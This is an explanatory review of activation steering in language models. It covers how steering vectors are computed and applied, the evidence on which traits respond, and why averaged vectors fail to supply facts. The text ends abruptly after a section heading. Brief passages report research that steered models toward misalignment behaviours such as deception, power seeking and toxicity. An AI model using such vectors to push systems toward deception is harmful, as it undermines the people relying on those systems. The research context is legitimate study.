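# The limits of activation steering for controlling language model behaviour

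## How activation steering works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. It doesn't change the user's prompt or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Researchers use it to make a model more or less formal, cheerful, flattering or likely to refuse a request. They also use it to test whether a pattern inside a model represents something such as flattery, by adding the pattern and seeing whether the model flatters more.

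### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token begins as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers, often several dozen, revises in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered a 7-billion-parameter model towards particular emotions and writing styles in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. Each activation in that model had 4,096 numbers.

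In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total as the residual stream. It is the token's original list of numbers plus the output of every layer so far. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's, which is how a "not" early in a sentence can affect a prediction near its end. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A steering vector is another term added to the stream, so it stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

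A layer first normalises its copy of the activation by dividing the numbers by a measure of their overall size. Doubling every number therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Layer Normalization* (2016) and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) both derive this property for their versions of the operation.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means. They run the model on texts that show a trait, record the activations at one layer and average them. They do the same with texts that lack the trait, then subtract the second average from the first. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or a neutral response. They combined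 each prompt with 20 questions and recorded the activations at layer 15, which gave 200 examples per vector.

The subtraction mostly cancels what the two sets of texts have in common, such as the subject of the questions, but it keeps any unintended differences between them. If the formal examples are also longer than the casual ones, the "formality" vector will partly encode length. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) took activations from multiple-choice answers and randomised whether A or B showed the trait, so that the vector would not encode the letter A.

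Applying the vector takes one line, here in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. The operation repeats for every token the researcher chooses to steer. A negative α pushes the activation away from the trait.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Three formal texts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 2). Three casual texts give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 1). The steering vector is the formal mean minus the casual mean, (3, 1). If a new prompt produces the activation (2, 3), adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 gives (5, 4), a coefficient of 2 gives (8, 5), and a coefficient of −1 gives (−1, 2).

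Because of normalisation, steering along one direction can shrink other information in the activation, in relative terms. A common form of normalisation divides each number by the root mean square of all the numbers, so the next layer receives the original (2, 3) as (0.78, 1.18) and the steered (5, 4) as (1.10, 0.88). The first number rises as intended, but the second falls, even though steering raised it from 3 to 4, because the activation as a whole grew proportionally more. Adding a steering vector both turns the activation towards that vector and changes the activation's length, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these two effects.

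### Concepts as directions

All this assumes that "more formal" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and to roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of furriness. If an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the model is representing its input as strongly involving fur. They also describe the best-known demonstration that such directions have effects, in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found it by training a second network to break activations into parts, not by subtracting means. They then held the activation along that direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked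 the model about its physical form, and it answered that it was the bridge.

Pushing an activation along one direction also moves it a little along others. A model appears to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. In the example above, if politeness lay along (0, 1), adding the formality vector (3, 1) would also make the model more polite.

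Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work that found weekdays and months arranged in circles, where no straight line can represent "later" because the day after Sunday is Monday again. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Steering needs only a weak version, in which moving some distance along v from ordinary activations should increase the trait. Subtracting two averages yields a vector whether or not this holds for a given trait, so the only way to find out is to test the vector.

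### From word pairs to persona vectors

Some earlier steering vectors were found by optimisation, with a separate training run for each. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called activation addition, which computes a vector by subtraction from as little as one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations and added it to the activations of a new prompt. Given the words "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love instead of the insult it had produced without steering. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

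One pair of words is a noisy sample of a trait, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.). Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at those letters, averaged the differences to get a vector, and added it at every token after the user's prompt. They tested every layer and found the largest effects somewhat before the middle of the network, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat.

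Konen and colleagues removed the need for an opposite by subtracting the average of all the other styles in their data, which suits a trait like surprise that has no obvious opposite. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) then automated the procedure. Given a trait's name and description, a pipeline writes prompts that encourage and discourage the trait, collects the model's responses and computes the difference. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used this method for 36 writing preferences in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They averaged over all the tokens of each response instead of taking a single position. They also filtered the responses first, because a model instructed to write in rhyme does not always do so.

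These differences in procedure matter when comparing results. Tan and colleagues, for example, steered only the last token, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt. Two papers can therefore use the same coefficient but apply different interventions.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

The model processes an instruction in the prompt together with the rest of the text, so "Be formal" can affect a condolence letter and a recipe differently. A steering vector, by contrast, is the same whatever the prompt contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so a model about to refuse gets the same push towards refusal as a model about to comply.

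Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes the weights. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning and steering with one formula. A linear step inside a layer computes Wh + b, where h is the activation, W is a matrix that multiplies it, and the bias b is a constant list of numbers. Fine-tuning can change W, and the resulting change in the output then depends on h. Steering changes only b, so it adds the same numbers whatever h is, though later layers may turn that addition into different effects on different prompts.

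Steering takes little compute and is easy to undo. It adds nothing to the prompt, and one number controls its strength. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two GPUs, and made a steering vector in less than five minutes on one GPU.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also compared steering with instructions on seven behaviours in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, measuring the average probability the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For hallucination, this was 0.54 with no intervention, 0.52 with an instruction encouraging it, 0.78 with the steering vector and 0.87 with both. The instruction did better than the vector at making the model prefer an immediate reward to a larger later one. The probability rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with the instruction, 0.66 with the vector and 0.94 with both. Across the seven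 behaviours, the vector alone, at a coefficient of 1, beat the instruction alone on four and lost on three, and adding the vector to the instruction raised the score further on five. These results make steering a useful supplement to prompting, but they are not good evidence that it can replace prompting.

### How researchers score the results

Researchers usually evaluate free text with a judge model, a second language model that grades outputs against written criteria. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score every response from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question, in separate calls. A trait score alone is not enough, because an output that repeats one cheerful word fifty times might be graded as very cheerful. Researchers also have to choose a coherence threshold, and a vector can succeed under one threshold and fail under another. Subbiah and colleagues required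 an average coherence of at least 75 when tuning their vectors, whereas earlier work had generally used 50. The judges themselves also need to be checked. Subbiah and colleagues note that the trait-expression judge from the persona-vector research agreed well with human raters on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. That agreement does not guarantee that the judge can grade rhyme or irony.

A second approach, which needs no judge, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two answers to the same question, one with the trait and one without. Researchers normally report the comparison in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For single-token answers such as A and B, this is the difference between their logits. The same shift in log-odds is a smaller change in probability near certainty: if the two answers are the only options, a shift of one unit takes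 the probability from 50% to about 73%, or from 95% to about 98%. Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They used the slope as their measure of how steerable a behaviour is. A negative slope means that increasing the coefficient makes the answer with the trait less probable relative to the other.

Xu and colleagues extended the idea to whole answers to separate a model's preference from its general competence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.03 to a favourable restaurant review and 0.01 to a matching hostile one. The preference log-odds are log(0.03/0.01), or about 1.1. For competence, which they call utility, they add the two probabilities and take the log-odds of the total, 0.04, which gives about −3.2. If steering cut both probabilities to a tenth, the preference would stay at 1.1 but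 the utility would fall to about −5.5, because the model had become less likely to write either review. The method is precise, but it tests only two prepared reviews out of all the acceptable ones a model could write, and a shift in log-odds may be too small to change a single word of the output.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text to see how much the vector damages its predictions. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions on sentences about weddings and left its predictions on other sentences about as good as before. Researchers can also test the fluency of steered output by measuring an unsteered model's perplexity on it. In Turner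 and colleagues' experiments on toxic language, steering the model OPT lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. This test can miss repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can look fluent.

On these measures steering often works, but it has three limits. First, a vector shifts a broad tendency such as flattery far more readily than it makes a model use a particular fact, such as a detail from Marie Curie's life. Second, too small a coefficient has no effect and too large a one ruins the text, and the workable range differs from model to model, partly because the same vector may be long or short relative to the activations it is added to. Third, adding αv can produce an activation unlike any that the model produces on ordinary text, which the later layers were not trained to handle. Xu and colleagues attribute most of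 the loss of utility under strong steering to such abnormal activations.

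## Which traits respond to steering and which do not

Steering usually works for personality traits, tone and some simple format rules. It usually fails to make a model imitate a particular person, rhyme or end on a set sentence. The evidence comes mostly from small open models, and steering for the same trait can work in one experiment and fail in another because the researchers built the vector differently.

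### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, first posted in November 2025, Bas and Novak studied 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits such as extraversion, misalignment behaviours such as deception and power seeking, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style and format cues such as capital letters. They added each steering vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and used 1,000 test prompts per behaviour. For comparison, they gave the same model a prompt that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 assigned the trait scores below, out of 100, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

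| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering results varied widely across style and format cues. Steering worked well for double spacing but often scored lower than prompting for capital letters. The two methods nearly tied on misalignment overall, but results for individual traits differed greatly. Steering scored more than 60 points above prompting on hallucination, but below the prompted Llama model on psychopathy. For Marie Curie and the profession of doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points below prompting.

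Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions already present in the model but does not supply knowledge.

Steering also made the answers less relevant and less coherent. Mean relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. Mean coherence was 49.3, just under the usual threshold of 50, compared with about 88 with prompting. Many of the answers behind the trait scores must have been ones no user would want. This damage also makes the hallucination result harder to interpret, because a vector that makes a model ramble could raise its hallucination score whatever trait the vector was derived from. Adding a random vector of the same length in the same place (a matched-norm random control) would show how much of the 60 points came from damage alone.

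A second experiment in the same paper ranks the categories differently. Bas and Novak varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression rose, peaked at a low or moderate value and then declined. Persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier, although personality had come first in the comparison with prompting. Bas and Novak do not reconcile the two rankings. Public figures came last in both, so they are the best evidence for the distinction between dispositions and knowledge. Pirates and vegan advocates are weaker evidence because they steered well at the right coefficient, even though Bas and Novak class them as depending on knowledge too.

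The study used one model and one layer, layer 15. Bas and Novak acknowledge that different behaviours may respond best at different layers, so the choice of layer, rather than the trait, may explain some of the failures. They also looked for a way to predict success from the vectors and found none. The separation between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with its trait score, so it explained about 0.2% of the variation in that score.

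### Thirty-six writing preferences in two models

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and coefficient separately for each trait, which removed part of the layer problem. The 36 traits came from PLUME, a benchmark of writing preferences, and were tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking comes from the same kinds of short questions they used to build and tune the vectors, so it shows each vector performing close to its best.

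Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitalising some words for emphasis. Six were among the ten least effective in both: tweet style, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional expressions (if/then statements) and screenplay. For other traits, effectiveness depended on the model. Steering worked very well for emojis in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen more often produced incoherent text, while Llama more often failed to show the trait.

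Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the successful traits follow habits the models already have and affect the structure or style of the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Some of their own results don't fit this explanation well. Rhetorical questions and capitalised words responded well to steering, even though they appear only here and there. Steering worked poorly for third-person narration, which runs through a whole text, and for if/then statements, which are common in advice.

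### Format rules and required words

Software can check whether a text is in lowercase or contains a given word, so these traits avoid the problem of unreliable judges. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested such rules on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each request with and without an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters", and used the mean difference between the activations at the last token of the prompt as the steering vector. They added this vector to the model's activations on requests that did not contain the instruction. For format rules, they scaled the vector separately for each activation, so that the activation's position along the vector matched the average when the instruction was present.

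With neither steering nor a written instruction, the models satisfied the format rules about 10% of the time. Steering alone raised this to about 30%, while writing the instruction in the prompt raised it to between 60% and 90%. Combining the two noticeably improved on the written instruction alone in two of the four models.

The average of 30% covers very different rules. For each rule and model, Stolfo and colleagues looked for a layer where steering improved accuracy on held-out examples without making the text repetitive, as judged by its perplexity. They left the model unsteered if no layer qualified. Their choices for prompts without written instructions show which rules responded:

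| Models in which some layer helped | Format rules |
|---|---|
| All four | all lowercase, all capitals, some capitalised words, bullet lists, highlighted text, no commas |
| Three | whole answer in quotation marks |
| One | JSON (a structured data format), title in double angle brackets |
| None | several labelled sections, a set closing sentence, choosing one of three set answers |

Stolfo and colleagues used only eight held-out examples per rule, so the entries in the middle of the table could easily change with more examples. They attribute the failure on closing sentences to averaging over prompts that each required a different sentence, such as "Hope you agree with me". The mean does not capture any particular sentence. For titles and set answers, the vectors sometimes pushed so hard towards the tokens associated with a rule that the model wrote a string of angle brackets.

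Steering models to write in all capitals worked to some degree in all four models that Stolfo and colleagues tested, while Bas and Novak's vector for capital letters often did worse than prompting. The results are compatible because Stolfo and colleagues compared steering with giving no instruction at all. Steering also had side effects in their study. One steered Phi-3 answer about a film villain was in capitals but repeated the same sentences about the character's redemption.

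Steering also made models include specific words more often. Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each word from 20 requests with and without an instruction to include it, and this worked in both models they tested. Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word raised the probability of that word, but subtracting the vector for including it succeeded in making the models avoid it.

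Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found almost no effect on required words with vectors made by subtraction. Their benchmark, SteerEval, defines each target at three levels of detail. One set of targets starts with enthusiasm, narrows it to celebratory emphasis and then requires the word "hooray". Another starts with redundancy, narrows it to restating each point in other words and then requires the string "(i.e.,". A judge model scored how well each output showed the target, from 0 to 4. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over language features, sentiment and personality:

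| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact word or string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 3.02 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.10 | 2.91 | 2.02 |
| Prompt | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.76 |

The steering vector computed as a difference of means beat the prompt on broad traits but had no measurable effect on exact words. A vector trained on pairs of good and bad answers did much better on exact words, though it scored lower in the other two models, at about 1.2 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one fixed vector can therefore make a model use a required word, so the difference of means failed at least partly because of how it finds the vector.

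Stolfo and colleagues may have succeeded with subtraction because they recorded activations just after an instruction that named the word. SteerEval instead supplies pairs of answers that differ as little as possible. A pair for "hooray" may differ in only a word or two, which leaves little for a difference of means to capture.

### Formality, difficulty and length

Steering can adjust formality by degrees. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) trained two small sets of additional weights, one on formal text and one on informal text. They ran the same text through the model with and without the additional weights and recorded how the activations changed, so the text's subject could not account for the difference. They then filtered out directions that varied little across examples and took a kind of average that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

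GPT-4.1 rated the formality of the steered answers on a scale from 1 to 10, giving 8.61 when they were steered to be more formal and 2.22 when they were steered to be less formal. Formality changed roughly linearly with the coefficient, and relevance and fluency stayed high except at extreme values. Steering with a plain difference of means, averaged over all the tokens of each answer, gave scores of 6.83 and 2.30, so the more elaborate method helped mainly when making answers more formal.

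How steerable a trait appears can depend heavily on how the steering vector is made. Wang and colleagues also steered the difficulty of explanations. With vectors made by subtracting activations at the last token only, Qwen2.5-7B's difficulty score ranged from 4.18 to 5.37. With activations averaged over the whole answer, it ranged from 2.85 to 8.00. Someone who had tried only the last token could have concluded that difficulty can't be steered. Steering toward simpler explanations also came with lower scientific accuracy. With Wang and colleagues' own method, accuracy was 6.85 for the simple explanations and 8.59 for the difficult ones.

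Verbosity is easier to measure because it only requires counting words. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to be brief and applied it to Phi-3 on a request for a film plot. The answer shrank from 324 words without steering to 203 at a coefficient of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. On 50 other requests, answer lengths also fell steadily as the coefficient rose. When the prompt set a maximum length, from one to five sentences, steering at a coefficient of 20 made the model keep to each limit more often.

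*How Much is Left?* (2026) used a different kind of vector, taken from a linear model trained to predict how many tokens remained in an answer. On school mathematics problems, adding the vector to Llama 3.1 8B in one direction cut the mean answer length from 227 tokens to 155 (32%), and adding it in the other direction raised the mean to 283 (25%). The experiment did not measure whether the answers stayed correct, although shortening can remove necessary working.

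*VERS* (2026) measured both accuracy and output length in models that write out their reasoning before answering. One fixed vector shortened the output by 45.8% on the same kind of problem and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of the same strength did not shorten the output, so the effect came from the vector's direction, not its strength. A difference-of-means vector and a prompt asking for concise solutions both saved fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by less.

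Steering towards longer text is harder to assess, because a broken model may fail to stop. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) therefore measures length only on answers that did not fail, and reports failures separately. Steering towards shorter text can also cause this failure. In "How Much is Left?", the strongest push towards shorter answers at layer 16 made a quarter of them run until the software cut them off. An average length can therefore hide a mixture of short answers and ones that failed to stop.

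Not every broad trait can be adjusted this way. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries written by 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sentiment, topic and readability responded, but toxicity generally appeared only at coefficients above 2, where the text also became incoherent, often repeating toxic words in loops. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. Their result seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's finding that misalignment behaviours are among the easiest to steer, although Bas and Novak do not name toxic language as one of those behaviours.

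### What separates the traits that steer

In these results, whether a trait is a continuous style or a discrete constraint does not reliably predict whether it responds to steering. Lowercase, bullet points and the absence of commas are discrete constraints that respond, while tweet and screenplay styles mostly don't. The distinction fits best in SteerEval, where the difference of means failed on exact words, but even there the trained vector recovered much of the loss.

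Subbiah and colleagues' suggestion about whole-text traits is appealing because a steering vector is the same at every token, and so should suit a trait that every token can show. Lowercase and formality fit this description. But a constant vector can also produce a local trait, such as bullet points, if the model already distinguishes the places where the trait belongs. Suppose the probability of a bullet is 20% at the start of a line and 0.001% in the middle of a sentence, and the vector adds 3 to the log-odds in both places. The probability rises to about 83% at the start of the line, but only to about 0.02% in mid-sentence, so the model writes a bulleted list with almost no stray bullets.

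On this view, steering depends on whether the model is already close to showing the trait in the right places. Stolfo and colleagues' results on languages help test this, because switching to any language changes nearly every token. With no written instruction in the prompt, they found a useful layer for German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Finnish in all four models. For Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Thai they found one only in Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the four, and for Punjabi and Gujarati they found none. The training data presumably contained much less Punjabi than German. Evidently, a trait that affects nearly every token can still be hard to steer if the model has trouble producing it at all.

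A trait can respond well to steering even if the model rarely shows it by default. In SteerEval, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's score on broad personality targets from 0.45 to 3.16 out of 4. On broad language features, the score rose from 1.16 to 3.12. How easily a model can produce a trait seems to predict steering success better than how often it does so by default. Toxicity fits this pattern less well, unless safety training makes toxic text hard for the model to produce as well as rare.

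Rhyme may be hard to steer because it requires planning. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that an exact rhyme or syllable count depends on the words still to come, so raising the probability of suitable next tokens cannot guarantee it. But researchers can steer rhyme when they specify the sound. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses average activation differences to steer models towards a family of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "night".

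The timing of steering also matters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models and found that steering could redirect a rhyme as the model wrote the rhyming word, though the effect was large enough to change behaviour in only two of seven test settings. Adding the same directions at the preceding line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. These models apparently chose the rhyme when they reached it, so a lack of planning does not explain why steering at that word was too weak in the other five settings. Larger models may differ. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering towards a chosen word became easier as models grew, although steering too strongly made a model use the word where it did not fit or write nothing else.

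Stolfo and colleagues' explanation for closing sentences may apply more widely. A general rhyming vector averages over poems with many different rhymes, so it may make the model write verse without specifying which sound the next line needs. A vector for one family of rhymes or one required word avoids this problem. The explanation also fits public figures, because each question about Marie Curie needs a different fact. On this account, steering works best when the same change is right for every prompt and the model can infer the details from the text it already has.

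That explanation accounts for more of the evidence than planning or whole-text style does, but third-person narration and conditional expressions don't fit it. Both seem to require much the same change everywhere and are well within the models' abilities, yet they ranked in the bottom ten for Qwen and for Llama. The judge may have contributed to these low scores, since its designers had not checked it against human ratings of traits like these. Software that counts pronouns and if-clauses could easily check the two scores.

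### Several traits at once

People usually have several writing preferences at once, such as a formal tone, bullet points and short sentences. Subbiah and colleagues tested four ways of combining steering vectors: adding them after removing their overlap, adding them at different layers, averaging them with their tuned coefficients, and averaging them after scaling each to length one.

When two vectors were combined, trait expression fell by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for each trait alone. Most of the methods that preserved more trait expression made the text incoherent. In Llama, removing the overlap between the vectors reduced expression the least, by 15.7 points, but left coherence at 56.0. Averaging vectors of length one at layer 20 was the only method that kept coherence above 75 in both models with a moderate loss of expression, about 20 points in Qwen and 23 in Llama. When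 four vectors were combined on tasks that involved writing emails and summaries, most methods produced no net expression of the requested traits.

Averaging the vectors causes some of this loss. If four vectors of length one are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of one half, and each trait gets only a quarter of the push it would get alone. The weaker push would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues averaged in more traits. They suggest raising the coefficient to compensate, but this means retuning it whenever the number of traits changes.

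Stolfo and colleagues had better results with pairs of rules in Phi-3. They steered for a format and a length limit together, and in a second test for lowercase and the absence of a word, adding each vector at its own layer. Compliance improved on both rules in each pair. However, they compared the results with no steering, whereas Subbiah and colleagues compared each combination with steering for one trait. The improvement therefore doesn't rule out interference between the vectors.

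Wang and colleagues steered the formality and difficulty of explanations together by adding the two vectors, and both scores changed smoothly as they varied the coefficients. Increasing either trait also increased the other, so producing formal but simple text requires adjusting both coefficients together.

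## Why steering does not supply facts

"Factual control" can mean making a model use a particular fact, making it more truthful in general, or changing its style without altering the facts in its answer. When researchers average a fact's effect into a vector and add that vector throughout a text, the model almost never uses the fact properly. Steering has raised scores for general truthfulness since 2023, though the gain varies with the model and with who judges the answers. There is much less evidence on whether steering can change a model's style without altering the facts.

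Bas and Novak reported low scores for public figures, which may be partly because steering does not supply particular facts. But imitating Marie Curie takes a manner of speaking as well as biographical knowledge, so we can't tell from those scores alone whether missing facts were the problem.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a user writes "My dog's name is Pepper" and then makes several requests. While that sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to it at every new token. If the user asks for the dog's name, the model retrieves "Pepper" when the reply reaches the name. If the user asks for a good walking route, the dog is slightly relevant, but its name hardly matters. The sentence therefore changes the model's activations differently for each question.

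To turn the sentence into a steering vector, a researcher records those changes on a few questions and averages them. The change for question q can be written as c + s(q), where c is the same for every question and s(q) varies. The average is c plus the mean of the s(q) terms, which largely cancel if they point in different directions. For example, if activations have two numbers, changes of (1, 4), (1, −3) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0). The differences between the questions were all in the second number, and they cancel in the average, so steering adds the same (1, 0) for every later question.

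*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) proposes this as the reason steering fails on facts. For a preference such as vegetarianism, c can be large, because the preference changes the answer to most questions about food in the same way. For a dog's name, c amounts to little more than a higher probability of writing "Pepper". Jumle presents this explanation as an interpretation that fits the results, not a proof.

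A small follow-up experiment supports the part about attention. Jumle gave two models the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and an identical prompt with the name Rocky, then copied activations from the Pepper run into the Rocky run, one position at a time, to find which position carries the name. Copying them at the name itself completely switched which name the model preferred, at every layer except the late ones, while copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The information evidently stayed at the position where the user had stated the name until late layers retrieved it from there. The test covered seven facts in models of 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

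### Facts stored as vectors

Jumle's main experiment used steering vectors as a memory for two open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. The 41 items to remember were 12 facts such as a pet's name or a home town, 15 broad preferences such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 single choices such as a favourite genre. For each item, Jumle ran the model on three ordinary follow-up messages, with and without the item before them, and averaged the differences in activations over the tokens of each message. Jumle then added the resulting vector at three late layers during a later conversation that no longer contained the item.

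The software added the vector only when the new conversation resembled the one that had produced it. With this condition and a coefficient of 2, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts matched the unsteered replies token for token. When Jumle removed the condition, only 6% to 10% did. The failures below therefore happened on prompts where the vector was supposed to act.

Jumle pre-registered the study, writing down the predictions and the criteria for passing them before running it. The main measure for facts was clean use, meaning a coherent reply that uses the correct value as a fact about the user. The test prompts were requests that required the fact but did not ask for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister.

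| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean use with the fact in the prompt | 96% | 98% |
| Clean use with the stored vector, at the best coefficient | 15% | 12% |
| Replies that mention the fact without clean use, at a coefficient of 2 | 89% | 86% |

Clean use was most common at a coefficient of 1. Below that, the models usually answered that they did not know. At 2, most replies were loops, and a typical answer about the dog's name began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Random vectors of the same length, vectors from other items and vectors from a neutral sentence never produced the right word. The stored vector therefore carried something specific to the fact, but only the word itself.

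Jumle also took the stored vectors at each layer and applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. Halfway through the network, the word expressing the fact had a median rank of about 70,000 among some 248,000 tokens. It reached the top ten only in the last sixth of the network, where the next word is determined. This technique is only approximate in earlier layers, so the low ranks there are weaker evidence than the model's behaviour.

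Yes/no questions test whether a model can reason from a fact without having to write it. Jumle asked questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?" and "Is my dog called Max?" in equal numbers. Without the fact, the models answered no every time and so scored 50%. With the fact in the prompt, they scored 94%. The vector did not improve accuracy at any coefficient. In the larger model at a coefficient of 2, it made "yes" more likely whether or not "yes" was correct. In the smaller model it lowered accuracy by 15 points, although Jumle had predicted no change.

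Adding this kind of vector at an earlier layer would probably not have helped, although it would have given the model more layers in which to use it. Jumle chose the late layers after trying layers 4 to 23 of the smaller model on some of the items and finding effects specific to a fact only in the last five.

### What happens to preferences

Steering worked better for broad preferences. A judge model scored each reply +1 if it was coherent and its recommendations suited the user, −1 if it was coherent but went against the preference, and 0 if it was neutral or incoherent. At a coefficient of 1, the stored vector raised the average score by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model, while putting the preference in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. A second set of samples gave nearly the same values. The effect was strong for vegetarians, vegans and early risers, but absent for people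 with coeliac disease, lactose intolerance or young children. Steering towards a single choice, such as a favourite genre, barely changed the replies at any coefficient.

At a coefficient of 2, the judge called 61% of the smaller model's replies incoherent and 41% of the larger model's, up from 14% and 3% without steering. Jumle had predicted a clear gain at coefficients of both 1 and 2, so this prediction failed in both models.

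That failure depends partly on the judge. The original judge was itself Qwen3.5-9B and was stricter about coherence than the others, so Jumle had four more models relabel all 34,200 replies. By majority vote of the three from other model families, the gains at a coefficient of 2 were 0.36 and 0.28, enough to pass. However, one of those three was Llama 3.1 8B, which Jumle excluded from the main conclusions because 48% of the replies it labelled as using a fact didn't contain the word. The prediction did not hold under either of the other two alone. The gain at a coefficient of 1 is therefore better evidence than the majority vote. The result for facts held under every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, although Jumle did not do a planned check against human labels.

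Steering vectors may store skills better than they store preferences. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored differences between an agent's successful and failed attempts at tasks such as online shopping, or between useful and useless steps within a failed attempt. For each new task, their system retrieved the differences from similar past tasks and combined them into a steering vector. Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 36.3 with these vectors, to 37.9 with written workflows, and to 41.9 with both. A single vector averaged over all the tasks lowered the score to 22.8, so a "skill" here is still specific to a type of task. Zhao and colleagues assumed that facts about the user should be stored as text, and Jumle set out to test this.

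### Dislikes recalled as likes

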